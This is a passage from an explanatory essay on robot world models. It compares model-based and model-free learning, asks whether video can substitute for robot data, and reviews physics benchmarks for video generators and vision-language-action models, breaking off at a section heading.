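Theorists have measured the advantage exactly in a simple case. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study systems that follow

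$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

Here $x$ is the state (a list of $n$ numbers), $u$ is the action (a list of $d$ numbers), and $w$ is random noise. The learner doesn't know the matrices $A$ and $B$. The cost at each step is a quadratic function of the state and action.

One task is to work out the long-run cost of a given controller. The model-based method estimates how each state leads to the next, then calculates the cost from that. The model-free method, least-squares temporal difference learning, fits the long-run cost directly to the observed costs. For one family of systems, after $T$ steps, the expected squared errors are of the order

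$$\text{model-based: } \frac{n^2}{T}, \qquad \text{model-free: at least } \frac{n^3}{T}$$

The model-free method therefore needs about $n$ times as much data to reach the same accuracy. For an arm with seven joints, each with a position and a velocity, $n$ is 14. A rough intuition is that each step provides $n$ numbers about the dynamics but only one about the cost. Tu and Recht also prove that no method can improve on the model-based rate for this family by more than a constant factor.

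The other task is to find the best controller. The model-free method here is policy gradient, which tries random variations and shifts towards those that turn out well. Its efficiency depends on the baseline, an estimate of the expected result that the method subtracts to reduce noise. The last column of this table shows the results of Tu and Recht's formulas for attempts of 100 steps with $n = 14$ and $d = 7$, ignoring constant factors.

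| Baseline | Attempts needed, relative to the model-based method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effectively none | $T^2 n^2$ | About 2 million |
| True expected cost from each state | $T n$ | 1,400 |
| True advantage of each action | $d$ | 7 |

With the best baseline, the gap no longer grows with the number of state variables, only with the number of action variables. But Tu and Recht give policy gradient the exact baselines, which normally can't be calculated without knowing the dynamics, so the gap is smallest when the model-free method already has much of the information a model would provide.

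The proofs assume that the dynamics are linear, that the learner observes the full state, and that the noise follows a bell curve. They compare particular algorithms as the amount of data grows toward infinity. In the second task, actions also carry no penalty, and the right action can cancel everything predictable about the next state. Almost none of these conditions hold in a kitchen, where a wine glass, for example, has strongly nonlinear dynamics because it stands until it topples.

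Theory doesn't always favour models by this much either. For environments with few states and actions, Tu and Recht found that the best known guarantees for model-based and model-free methods differed only by a factor that depended on the length of the task, not on the number of states. Zihan Zhang and colleagues closed that gap in 2020. But Tu and Recht also cite a proof by Sun and colleagues that, on some problems, the data needed by any model-free method grows exponentially with the length of the task, while the data needed by a model-based one does not. In those problems, each part of the state depends on only a few others, so the dynamics are much simpler than the values they produce. Whether a model saves data probably depends on whether the world is easier to describe than the right behaviour in it.

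### Replaying experience instead of modelling it

An agent can also reuse experience without learning a model. A replay buffer stores the state, action, reward and next state from past steps, and the agent trains on random samples from the buffer. One collision with the wine glass can then contribute to hundreds of updates.

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, argue that a replay buffer is itself a limited kind of model. Given a recorded state and action, it returns exactly what followed. A learned model used only to predict one step ahead from those same states and actions can at best match the buffer.

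Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on 26 Atari games against SimPLe, which Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. SimPLe trained its policies inside a video model of each game, after about 100,000 real interactions, or two hours of play. Kaiser and colleagues had compared it with Rainbow DQN, a model-free agent with a replay buffer, but Rainbow's usual settings were meant for 50 million interactions. Van Hasselt and colleagues made Rainbow train four times as often, start replaying sooner, and use rewards over 20 steps instead of 3.

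The adjusted Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% ahead by 100,000. It scored higher in 17 of the 26 games. It also needed less computation, training on 3.2 million replayed steps compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million imagined ones.

A learned model can even make training unstable. From a recorded state, the model may predict a next state that never appears in the recordings. The agent then updates its value estimate for the recorded state using its estimate for the predicted one. No data correct that second estimate, so the errors can grow without limit. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that this can happen even with simple linear value estimates, but not with uniform replay of complete episodes.

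### What replay cannot do

A replay buffer records only the actions the agent took and their results. If the arm once swung the cup quickly past the glass, the buffer has the result of that swing but not of a slower or wider one. A learned model can estimate the results of those other swings, even in a scene the arm has never encountered. A model can also learn from video that lacks actions and rewards, both of which an agent like Rainbow needs.

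Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore expect models to be more useful for planning from the current state, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, than for generating extra training data. A model's mistakes do less damage in planning. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent tries it, fails, and records the experience needed to correct the model.

They also suggest running models backwards to estimate which states could have led to a known one. An error in the model then puts a wrong value on an imaginary state, which matters less than a wrong value on a real one. In a small four-room maze, agents learned faster with backward models than with forward ones. Plain replay did about as well early on and slightly better later.

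Imagination training goes beyond replay because the policy chooses new actions from each recorded starting point. But SimPLe did that too and still performed worse than Rainbow, so imagining new actions helps only if the model predicts their results well enough.

### Low-data benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these 26 games with 100,000 interactions each, under the name Atari 100k. They report a human-normalised score:

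$$\frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

*DyMoDreamer* (2025) presents a world-model agent with a mean score of 156.6% and a median of 71.3% across games, where 0% is random play and 100% is the human score. DreamerV3 has a mean of 125% and a median of 49%. A few very high scores inflate the means. In half of the games, DreamerV3 gets less than half of the way from random play to the human score.

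Neither agent leads the benchmark. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names EfficientZero V2 as the best agent and BBF as a notable model-free one. EfficientZero V2 had a mean score of about 243% and BBF about 225% in the papers that introduced them, both far above the Dreamer family. EfficientZero V2 searches with a learned model before each move, the use of a model that van Hasselt and colleagues thought most promising. BBF relies on replay, but it also trains its network to predict future latent representations. Prediction therefore seems to help when data are scarce, even for agents that never plan or practise inside a model.

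*NASDAQ* (2026), which also combines Q-learning with dynamics prediction, reports no consistent winner across games. Its agent scored higher than DreamerV3 at Asterix (1,320 to 1,062) but much lower at Battle Zone (4,880 to 20,300).

In the game Freeway, the player has to get a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. *DyMoDreamer* explains that random play will almost never earn a point within the budget, and DreamerV3 scores zero. Better prediction doesn't remove this limit, because an agent can model the traffic perfectly without learning that crossing earns points.

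Atari 100k also can't measure how much experience an agent saves by reusing a model across tasks, because each agent learns each game from scratch and has only one goal in it. The benchmark may therefore underestimate how useful a world model would be to a household robot with hundreds of tasks.

### Walking in an hour, or in 20 minutes

Wu and colleagues compared DayDreamer with model-free methods on four physical robots. DayDreamer taught the four-legged robot to walk, while soft actor-critic, a popular model-free method, only taught it to roll over. On two arms that moved objects between bins, DayDreamer learned the task in 8 to 10 hours and the model-free methods did not. On a small wheeled robot that had to reach a fixed spot, the model-free method DrQ-v2 did about as well as DayDreamer.

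Weeks later, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, taught the same model of four-legged robot to walk in 20 minutes without a world model. The robot needed 20,000 steps instead of 72,000, and it learned indoors and on grass, mulch and a hiking trail. They used a known algorithm with more updates per step, and kept those updates stable with layer normalisation, a standard technique. As with Rainbow, the world model had no advantage over a better-tuned model-free method.

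The two tasks differed, though. Smith and colleagues limited each leg to a range of angles around a standing pose, and a separate learned policy got the robot up after a fall. DayDreamer's robot started on its back and took about 25 minutes to learn to stand. Both walking robots sensed only their own bodies. DayDreamer's clearest advantage was on robot arms, which had to find objects in camera images and received few rewards. That fits the theory that models help most when rewards carry little information, but no follow-up like Smith's tested the arms, so nobody knows whether better tuning would have closed that gap too.

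Real time is also not the only way to compare training methods. Smith and colleagues list an earlier project that trained the same kind of robot on 1.2 billion steps in a physics engine and none in reality, so it used less real experience than either of the other two.

### Teenagers and toddlers

The teenager in LeCun's example, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours by the age of 17. Like V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours of robot video, the 20 hours of driving add a small amount to a much larger store of earlier experience. LeCun would probably agree, since he argues that the earlier experience supplies the world model. But this means the example shows that people reuse what they have learned, not that they need little data. The teenager also spent much of that time walking, cycling and throwing things, not just watching.

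Evolution is harder to account for because it shaped the brain that does the learning, and nobody knows how to convert its contribution into hours of data. One way to investigate is to train a network on what a child sees and find out what else it needs.

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on 868 hours of video from BabyView, a collection recorded by cameras that young children wore. The footage came from 34 children and was equal to about three months of waking life. The network received one full image and a tenth of another taken a fraction of a second later, and had to fill in the rest. Since the first image showed what everything looked like, the network mainly had to work out what had moved.

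The researchers then tested the network without further training. To find the edges of an object, for example, they shifted one small patch of it and checked which other parts of the predicted image moved too. Given a pair of images like those from two eyes, the network could tell which of two points was farther away more than 90% of the time. It also scored close to 100% on most kinds of simple physical interaction, such as a hand pushing one object into another. A version trained on 132 hours from one child, less than 1% of the 16,000 hours LeCun assumes for a four-year-old, did about as well on most tests.

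This is impressive, but the tests were narrow. In the physics test, a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting image was, so the network only had to do better than assuming that nothing moved. The network also processes two images at a time, so it has no memory of objects that go out of sight, and it didn't control anything. The researchers hand-wrote the procedures for extracting depth and objects, and suggest that evolution may supply something similar as compact, built-in circuits.

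Another experiment had a much more negative result. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of video from three children's head cameras. They tested it on IntPhys2, which pairs a possible video with an impossible one, such as one in which an object vanishes behind a screen. The network should predict the impossible one less accurately.

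| System | Training video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children | 50% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | The same | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.7 million hours | 52% |
| People | Not applicable | 96% |

Guessing would give 50%, so thousands of times more video made essentially no difference. Su and colleagues suspect that children learn physics partly from their own movements, which the videos don't record.

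The two experiments are compatible. Aw and colleagues also found that V-JEPA 2 did worse on their physics test when it learned from children's video, so their success came largely from a different training task and a different way of reading out the answers. A few hundred hours of video seem to be enough to learn how visible things move over half a second. No network in either study learned from a child's video that hidden objects continue to exist, which infants know before their first birthday.

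### Does video replace robot data?

In practice, a robot developer needs to know how many hours of robot recordings a given amount of video can save, but the best evidence so far is indirect.

When Assran and colleagues increased V-JEPA 2's training set from 2 million videos to 22 million, its average accuracy on six image and video classification tests rose by only 1 percentage point. In a separate comparison, training on the more relevant YouTube scenes instead of all of them raised accuracy by 1.4 points. These tests didn't involve robots, but they suggest that the relevance of training data can matter as much as its quantity.

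Ye and colleagues kept the amount of robot data at 500 hours and changed the video generator. DreamZero scored 50% on easy tasks with a 14-billion-parameter generator and 21% with a 5-billion-parameter one, so a larger generator can improve results from the same recordings. The type of recording also mattered. The score was 33% when the 500 hours consisted of many repetitions of 70 tasks. Because the value of an hour of robot data varies with the generator and the type of recording, any estimate of how much video it is equivalent to is uncertain.

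*ZimaBlue*'s four models, described earlier, allow a crude comparison of robot data with video. Adding 6,000 hours of robot recordings raised success by 10 percentage points, or about 1.7 points per thousand hours. The next 60,000 hours, all first-person video, raised it by about 21 points, or 0.35 per thousand hours, and a further 60,000 hours of video raised it by about half as much. These figures make an hour of robot data worth about five hours of video, but with 120 trials per model, the true figure could easily be anywhere from one to ten. Even at ten, video would be the cheaper way to get the same improvement if an hour of it costs less than a tenth as much to collect.

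Language-model developers can consult scaling laws, which are measured curves of how performance changes with data and model size. Ye and colleagues say world action models still lack such evidence. To find out how much robot data can be replaced with video, researchers would have to vary the amount of each independently and test a model trained on every combination on real robots.

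## Does predicting images amount to knowing what actions do?

Video can replace robot recordings only if it contains what the robot needs to learn. Critics say that much of this is missing. Their argument, which we can call the grounding objection, has three parts. Video shows what usually happens, not what would happen if the robot did something else. A network can predict video well without learning the physical laws behind it. And cameras don't record force, friction, weight or touch.

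### What people do and what would happen

Suppose a network trains on 1,000 home videos in which someone moves a cup towards a tray, with a wine glass in view. In half of them the glass stands in the cup's path, and in the other half it stands a little behind the path. The camera is at counter height, so the two cases look the same on video. The people moving the cup can see the difference, and they nearly always steer around a glass that is in the way.

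| Position of the glass | Clips | Person swings wide | Person goes straight | Glass topples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the path | 500 | 490 | 10 | 10 |
| Behind the path | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

If a glass topples in 10 of 1,000 clips of people moving past it, a network trained on those clips will put the risk at 1%. But a robot that always goes straight will hit the glass half the time. The clips show few of the accidents that would have taught the network this, because the people were skilled enough to avoid them.

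Labelling the actions doesn't solve the problem here. People went straight in 510 clips and toppled the glass in 10 of them, so the estimated risk of going straight rises only to 2%. With $a$ for the action, $y$ for the outcome and $h$ for the position of the glass, the two probabilities are

$$p(y\mid a)=\sum_h p(h\mid a)\,p(y\mid a,h), \qquad p(y\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_h p(h)\,p(y\mid a,h)$$

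The recordings weight each position by how often people went straight in it, so a glass in the way gets a weight of 10/510. The correct weight for the robot is one half, because it can't see where the glass is. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same failure in agents built from language models, where hidden factors can influence both the choice of action and the result.

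A better-placed camera would fix the problem in this example. Letting the robot go straight in a few randomly chosen scenes would also fix it, though some glasses would be broken. Recordings of a remotely controlled robot can mislead in the same way, like those of the full and empty cups in the first section.

The training objective matters too. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, point out that the usual one does not separate what an action caused from what merely happened alongside it. They train latent models on physical interventions and penalise errors in the predicted *effect* of an action, as well as in the predicted future. On a version of LeWorldModel, this reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% compared with a model trained on the same data without the extra penalty. Training a model this way from scratch made its ordinary predictions less accurate, but fine-tuning an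 existing model this way did not.

### Changing one object in a scene

In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether video generators respond correctly when one thing in a scene changes. They built 50 simulated scenes in which one event sets off the next, as in a row of dominoes. They deleted, moved or resized an object, or changed its mass, and simulated each scene again to get the correct result. They gave nine openly available generators the first frame and a text description of each scene, with and without the change. A change of mass appeared only in the text, because it doesn't affect the first frame.

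The generators did badly on all four kinds of change. Some produced nearly the same video whether or not the change should have mattered. Others changed the video in the wrong way and disturbed motion that should have stayed the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, no generator scored much above 0.3 at preserving that motion.

These results don't clearly show that the generators misunderstand causes, because most of the videos failed in a more basic way first. In 84% of a sample of 90 videos, the first error was that objects changed or vanished, or that an expected event never happened. The generators also didn't receive a robot's actions as input, so the test doesn't show what they could learn from a modest number of action recordings.

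### How many actions need labels?

Hafner and colleagues ran the best-known test of this question with Dreamer 4. They trained each version of the model on the same 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but supplied the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only some of it. Each version then predicted 16 frames (0.8 seconds of play) from new recordings and the actions in them.

They compared the predictions with the real video on two measures. PSNR is based on the average squared error per pixel, and SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. They report each result as a share of the improvement that a full set of action labels brings:

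$$\text{share} = \frac{q_{\text{some labels}} - q_{\text{no labels}}}{q_{\text{all labels}} - q_{\text{no labels}}}$$

where $q$ is the score on either measure.

| Actions supplied | Tested on | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours (0.4%) | Ordinary play | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours (3.9%) | Ordinary play | 85% | 100% |
| Only those from the Overworld | The Nether and the End | 76% | 80% |

The last row is the most surprising. The Overworld is Minecraft's normal landscape of forests, deserts and oceans. The Nether is full of lava and red blocks, and the End has yellow ground and black towers. The model was trained on video of the Nether and the End without any record of the player's actions, yet it could still predict fairly well what actions would do there.

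Hafner and colleagues explain that video without action labels teaches a model what could happen next, and an action then narrows the possibilities. The model can learn from unlabelled video alone that a block may break or stay whole, so it needs only a few hours of labelled video to learn which inputs break blocks. This is a strong reply to the claim that unlabelled video teaches nothing about acting.

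But Minecraft makes the problem easier than a kitchen does. The model trains on the same screen the player saw, so the player's choices rarely depend on something missing from the recording, which was the problem in the wine glass example. The controls are also the same in every video, whereas a person's hand and a robot's gripper move differently. And turning the player's view changes almost every pixel, so a model could probably get much of its score by learning how the mouse turns the view, without learning the rarer effects of actions on objects.

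The evidence from robots is less clear-cut but encouraging. V-JEPA 2-AC learned to plan from under 62 hours of robot recordings, and DreamZero adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of recordings. Hafner and colleagues also trained Dreamer 4 on robot data. People could steer the arm in the model's generated video to pick up objects or flip a bowl, though the paper gives only examples and no success rate.

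### Inferring actions from the video

Another reply is that a network can work out for itself what the actions were. In a latent action model, one network compares two successive frames and outputs a short code for what changed. Another has to predict the second frame from the first frame and the code:

$$c_t = f(o_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad \hat o_{t+1} = g(o_t, c_t)$$

The code $c_t$ must be too short to contain the second frame, or the network would copy the frame into it. The original Genie, which Jake Bruce and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, allowed only eight codes. After training on videos of platform games, the codes corresponded to moves such as left, right and jump, although the training data didn't include the players' button presses. A small set of labelled recordings can then link the codes to real commands.

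The weakness is that the code describes whatever changed, which in a home video could include the camera shaking or somebody walking past as well as what the agent did. Alexander Nikulin and colleagues found in 2025 that moving backgrounds badly disrupted the method. They also found that supplying true actions for as little as 2.5% of the data while learning the codes improved later performance about fourfold. Latent actions therefore seem to reduce the need for action labels but not eliminate it.

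The codes can also mix an action with its result. If the glass falls in one clip but not in another, the network may learn one code for "straight, and the glass falls" and another for "straight, and it stays up". A planner would choose the second code, but the robot can only choose to go straight, not whether the glass stays up.

### Bouncing balls and orbiting planets

A model that had learned the laws of motion could predict the results of actions that nobody had recorded. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues tested whether video generators learn such laws. They trained networks from scratch on up to 3 million simple animations of moving and colliding balls. Each network was then given the first three frames of a new animation, enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest.

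A network with 310 million parameters was trained on all 3 million animations. When it predicted the motion of a ball at constant speed, its velocity error was 0.012 for sizes and speeds within the range of the training data, which is almost perfect because the measurement method itself has an error of 0.010. Outside that range, the error was 0.427. More data and larger networks steadily improved predictions inside the range but not outside it.

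The networks seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a rule. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a network could make a slow ball reverse direction for no reason. After training on red balls and blue squares, a network could turn a red square into a ball, apparently because it gave colour more weight than shape.

However, the networks did much better with new *combinations* of familiar things. In another test, each scene contained four out of eight kinds of object, which fell and hit one another. As the training set grew from 600,000 videos of 6 combinations to 6 million videos of 60, the share of physically abnormal videos for unfamiliar combinations dropped from 67% to 10%. Because the number of videos and the number of combinations grew together, we can't tell which mattered more.

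This second result is probably more relevant to most household robots. A new kitchen mostly contains familiar objects in a new arrangement, and internet video covers a very wide range of speeds and sizes. The failure outside the training range matters more for rare events, including accidents. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that the most important physical events, such as safety-critical failures, may never appear in a fixed set of recordings.

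Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a physical law inside a network that already predicted well. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of where planets would go next were nearly perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is the maximum. They then trained it further to output the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers followed. The correct law is

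$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and $r$ is the distance between them. The program found a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all.

A network can predict a planet's orbit without knowing the force law, by fitting an ellipse to the planet's past positions and extending it, much as Kepler did before Newton. If a rocket pushed the planet, Newton's law would still give the right path, but the extended ellipse would be wrong. A robot pushes things all the time, so it needs something closer to Newton's law to predict the results.

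Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that prediction can lead to that kind of knowledge if the network has a suitable design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. Their network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly, which makes distances hard to compute. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. Their network still fitted ellipses when it had a long memory, but it developed an internal representation of the force when they restricted it to the most recent positions.

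So training on prediction did not make the failure in Vafa's experiment inevitable. But the researchers already knew that a planet's next position depends only on its last two positions, so a short memory would be enough. A robot often needs a long memory, for example to remember how heavy a cup felt.

### Physics tests in 2026

Commercial video generators train on far more varied data than these small networks, and they have become much better at physics, though unevenly. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight generators on 40 tasks in October 2026. Each generator received a picture of an experiment and a description of how it should proceed, and software measured the resulting video. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, whatever its speed, so the software can check that ratio without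 knowing the scale of the picture.

The table shows scores out of 100 for three of the best generators and an older one, CogVideoX1.5.

| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax-H3 | Cosmos 3 Super | CogVideoX1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 97 | 98 | 98 | 94 |
| Height of successive bounces | 91 | 88 | 57 | 4 |
| Block toppling over an edge | 34 | 67 | 34 | 0 |
| Free fall | 30 | 26 | 35 | 18 |
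| Collision of equal masses | 25 | 26 | 15 | 8 |
| All 40 tasks | 58 | 55 | 42 | 19 |

The best video generator scored three times as high as CogVideoX1.5. All eight generators did well at connected vessels, where the right answer is a stable arrangement, and badly at free fall, where the timing has to be right. Every free-fall video passed a check that the objects stayed consistent, so the low scores there come from the motion. Simulated videos with correct physics averaged 97.5, so correct motion can score highly. But the scores are only a rough guide to what people perceive. They matched a human judge's ranking of pairs of videos 52% of the time, while two human judges matched each other 57% of the time.

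Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, compare two objects in the same video. A generated block that slides down a ramp may look perfectly natural. If a heavier block on an identical ramp arrives later, though, something is wrong, because mass makes no difference to the time. For two quantities $F_1$ and $F_2$ that should be equal, the score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{|F_1| + |F_2|}$$

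so arrival times of 1 second and 1.5 seconds would score 0.8. Across eight kinds of motion, the best of six generators averaged 0.42, although all six scored about 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. None scored above 0.08 on momentum, which tests how far a block moves when a ball hits it. This is a bad sign for robots, which are always moving one object with another.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues found that the larger versions of Wan2.2 and Cosmos 2.5 scored higher on average for physical consistency, which seems to contradict their conclusion that larger networks are not more consistent. The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 averaged 0.42, compared with 0.21 for the 5-billion version, and the larger version of Cosmos 2.5 averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the smaller. The larger versions did worse on some tests, including momentum.

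Other tests give higher scores. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), Sora 2 scored 0.69 and Veo 3 scored 0.68 on physics questions, well ahead of the open models tested. But these scores are based on a vision-language model's answers to questions about the videos, and such models are poor at judging physics. When Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested four of them on detecting violations of physics, the best was right about two-thirds of the time.

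Even careful benchmarks can mislead. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited a leading benchmark that compares generated videos with films of real experiments. It found that 57.6% of the samples had unclear or wrong instructions, or irrelevant movement in the films. After corrections, Wan 2.2 fell from first to third among six generators. Small differences between generators on any of these tests are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

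The low scores also don't rule out using such generators in robots. A policy that replans every second or so doesn't need an exact law of free fall, and many world action models use only the generator's internal features. Engineers usually train the generator further on robot data, a step these tests leave out. The scores are a much greater concern for learned simulators, which have to predict the whole course of a fall or collision.

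### What cameras don't record

Suppose a gripper holds a cup between two fingers, each pressing with force $N$. With $m$ for the cup's mass, $g$ for the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ for the friction coefficient, the cup stays up if

$$N \ge \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

To hold an empty 300-gram cup with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger of a gripper must press with about 3 newtons. With 300 grams of coffee in the cup, each finger must press with 6 newtons, or 12 if the cup's surface is also wet and the friction is halved. With a lid on, the cup could look almost the same in all three cases. The gripper number in a typical seven-number action sets how far the fingers open, not how hard they press.

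Rodney Brooks, who had argued in 1991 that robots should do without internal models, made a different argument, centred on touch, in his September 2025 essay "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity". He criticised companies that hoped to teach humanoid robots manual skills mainly from videos of people. He pointed out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and described an experiment by Roland Johansson in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long as usual to light a match, despite being able to see it clearly.

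Brooks adds that earlier successes in learning from data relied on decades of work on recording and representing speech and images, and that nothing comparable exists for touch. The internet contains billions of videos but almost no recordings of what hands feel when they touch things.

This argument is strong for human-level dexterity but weaker for the tasks robots do now. Most people who steer robots by remote control feel little or nothing of what the gripper touches, yet they can demonstrate folding shirts and clearing tables, so sight must be enough for those tasks with those grippers. Vision also gives indirect evidence of force, since a slipping cup moves and a paper cup bends as it is crushed. Once a robot has lifted an object, it can also gauge the object's weight from the strain on its joints.

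Researchers have started to build world models that predict touch. One is 3D World Simulator, whose touch readings helped policies assemble parts. In 2026 Carolina Higuera and colleagues published another, which predicts both camera images and touch. Objects hidden by the hand were less likely to vanish or jump in its predictions than in those of a vision-only version. It also planned better on real robots, especially in tasks with several steps and a lot of contact. These results support Brooks on the value of touch, but they also show that prediction isn't limited to camera images.

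Getting the data will be the harder problem. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* says that a world model should handle every sense, but also that the open internet is the only source of physical data with enough variety. These positions conflict for touch, which online video doesn't capture. Someone will have to record it with robots or sensor gloves, which will cost much more than downloading video.

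### Levine's sporks

Sergey Levine, who helped to develop visual foresight, extends the argument beyond touch in his 2025 essay "Sporks of AGI". A spork combines a spoon and a fork but works poorly as either. Levine applies the name to substitutes for real robot data, such as simulation, videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers.

Levine argues that a substitute for real robot data helps only with behaviour that works on the real robot, that people can produce with the substitute, and that the network doesn't treat as separate from the robot's own. A person may lift a cup by hooking a finger through its handle, but a two-jaw gripper can't. Developers can discard videos of such grasps or edit the hand to look like a gripper, but this limits what the robot can learn. A more powerful network is also better at distinguishing a human hand from a gripper, so it may learn separate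 behaviour for each. Levine concludes that robots need large amounts of real robot data, with substitutes as a supplement.

Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence, which builds VLAs from large collections of robot data, so his conclusion suits the company's strategy. The conclusion also doesn't fit all the evidence. In *ZimaBlue*'s experiment, adding first-person video greatly raised success on a real arm, so what the network learned from human hands evidently carried over to the robot. But every version in that experiment was also trained on robot recordings, as Levine recommends. No system described so far has learned to control a robot from human video alone.

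### The kitten that walked and the kitten that was carried

In the classic experiment on learning by watching, from 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark. For three hours a day, each pair went into a lighted drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness, and a system of bars passed its movements on to a small gondola carrying the other. Both saw much the same thing, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

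The kittens that had walked learned to use their sight normally. They put out their paws when a person lowered them towards a table, and they avoided the deep side of a glass-covered drop. The carried kittens didn't put out their paws and chose between the two sides more or less at random. They could follow a moving object with their eyes but couldn't guide their own movements by sight.

V-JEPA 2 was in a similar position before it was trained on robot data, because it had no input for actions. The results with the kittens therefore support the view that some experience of acting is necessary.

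The comparison has limits, though. The carried kittens could move their legs, but this had no effect on what they saw, so they may have learned to *ignore* the connection between movement and sight. A network that trains on video has no body, so it can't learn to ignore that connection. The kittens also saw little except stripes, which is far less variety than a million hours of varied video provides.

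The carried kittens recovered after two days of moving freely in a lighted room. This fits the Dreamer 4 result, in which a little data with actions was enough to make use of a lot of video without them. But Held and Hein didn't test whether the hours in the gondola sped up the recovery, which is what someone who wants to train robots on video would most like to know.

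## Can robots and agents manage without a learned perceptual model?

Some capable robots and agents were never trained to predict what a camera will see next. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn to copy recorded commands, walking robots practise in hand-written physics engines, coding agents assemble robot programs from existing parts, and general-purpose language models work out the rules of unfamiliar games. All four methods have produced impressive results in the past few years. But several of these systems also contain a predictive model of some kind.

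### How a VLA learns

A VLA learns to act from recordings of robots at work, most of them steered by people. In Ai, Amin and colleagues' *π0.7* (2026), which describes Physical Intelligence's VLA of that name, the training objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, c)\right]$$

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the recorded commands $a$ as probable as possible, given recent observations $o$ and a prompt $c$. This objective doesn't include the next observation.

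The first VLA, RT-2, output its commands as text tokens, a format that Kadam and Parsa consider too slow and coarse for fast, dexterous movement. Most leading VLAs now add a smaller network, the action expert, which turns random noise into a sequence of commands, much as a world action model (WAM) turns noise into video. π0.7 combines a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model with an 860-million-parameter action expert. It generates 50 commands at a time, enough for one second on most of the company's robots, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before the model generates more.

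A policy that copies recordings also copies the mistakes in them. Ai and colleagues therefore label the recordings used to train their policy, π0.7, with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. At run time, they prompt π0.7 for a fast attempt with a score of 5 and no mistakes. The policy kept getting better at folding laundry as they added labeled recordings of progressively lower quality, but adding them without labels could make it worse.

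### What the best VLAs can do

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it was trained on, such as making espresso and building boxes. It succeeds 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a different robot.

π0.7's best-known result is folding shirts with a pair of large industrial arms that appeared in none of its laundry recordings. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who had steered other robots for an average of 375 hours but had never folded shirts with these arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. π0.7 was trained on many recordings of smaller robots folding, so the skill wasn't new, but it changed its grip to suit the larger arms.

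π0.7 needed help with longer new tasks. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when just told to, but it could when a person talked it through the steps. Ai and colleagues then trained a second policy to give those instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person. They admit that it is hard to say which tasks are really new to a model with so much training data, because the recordings may include related skills.

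Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from 2025, reasons in words between actions. Kadam and Parsa report that it transfers skills between two kinds of two-armed robot and a humanoid, using a method whose design its developers have not described. They also report that an earlier Physical Intelligence model, π*0.6, learned from its own attempts by reinforcement learning. On its hardest tasks, this training more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

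Customers have started to use VLAs too. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows an unoccupied wheel loader filling a dump truck in Utah, and a robot removing rough edges from machined parts after its makers had worked with the company's model for four days. The announcement shows a wide range of uses but gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how reliable the robots are. Investors are evidently optimistic. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was seeking at least $1 billion in October.

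### A VLA with a world model inside

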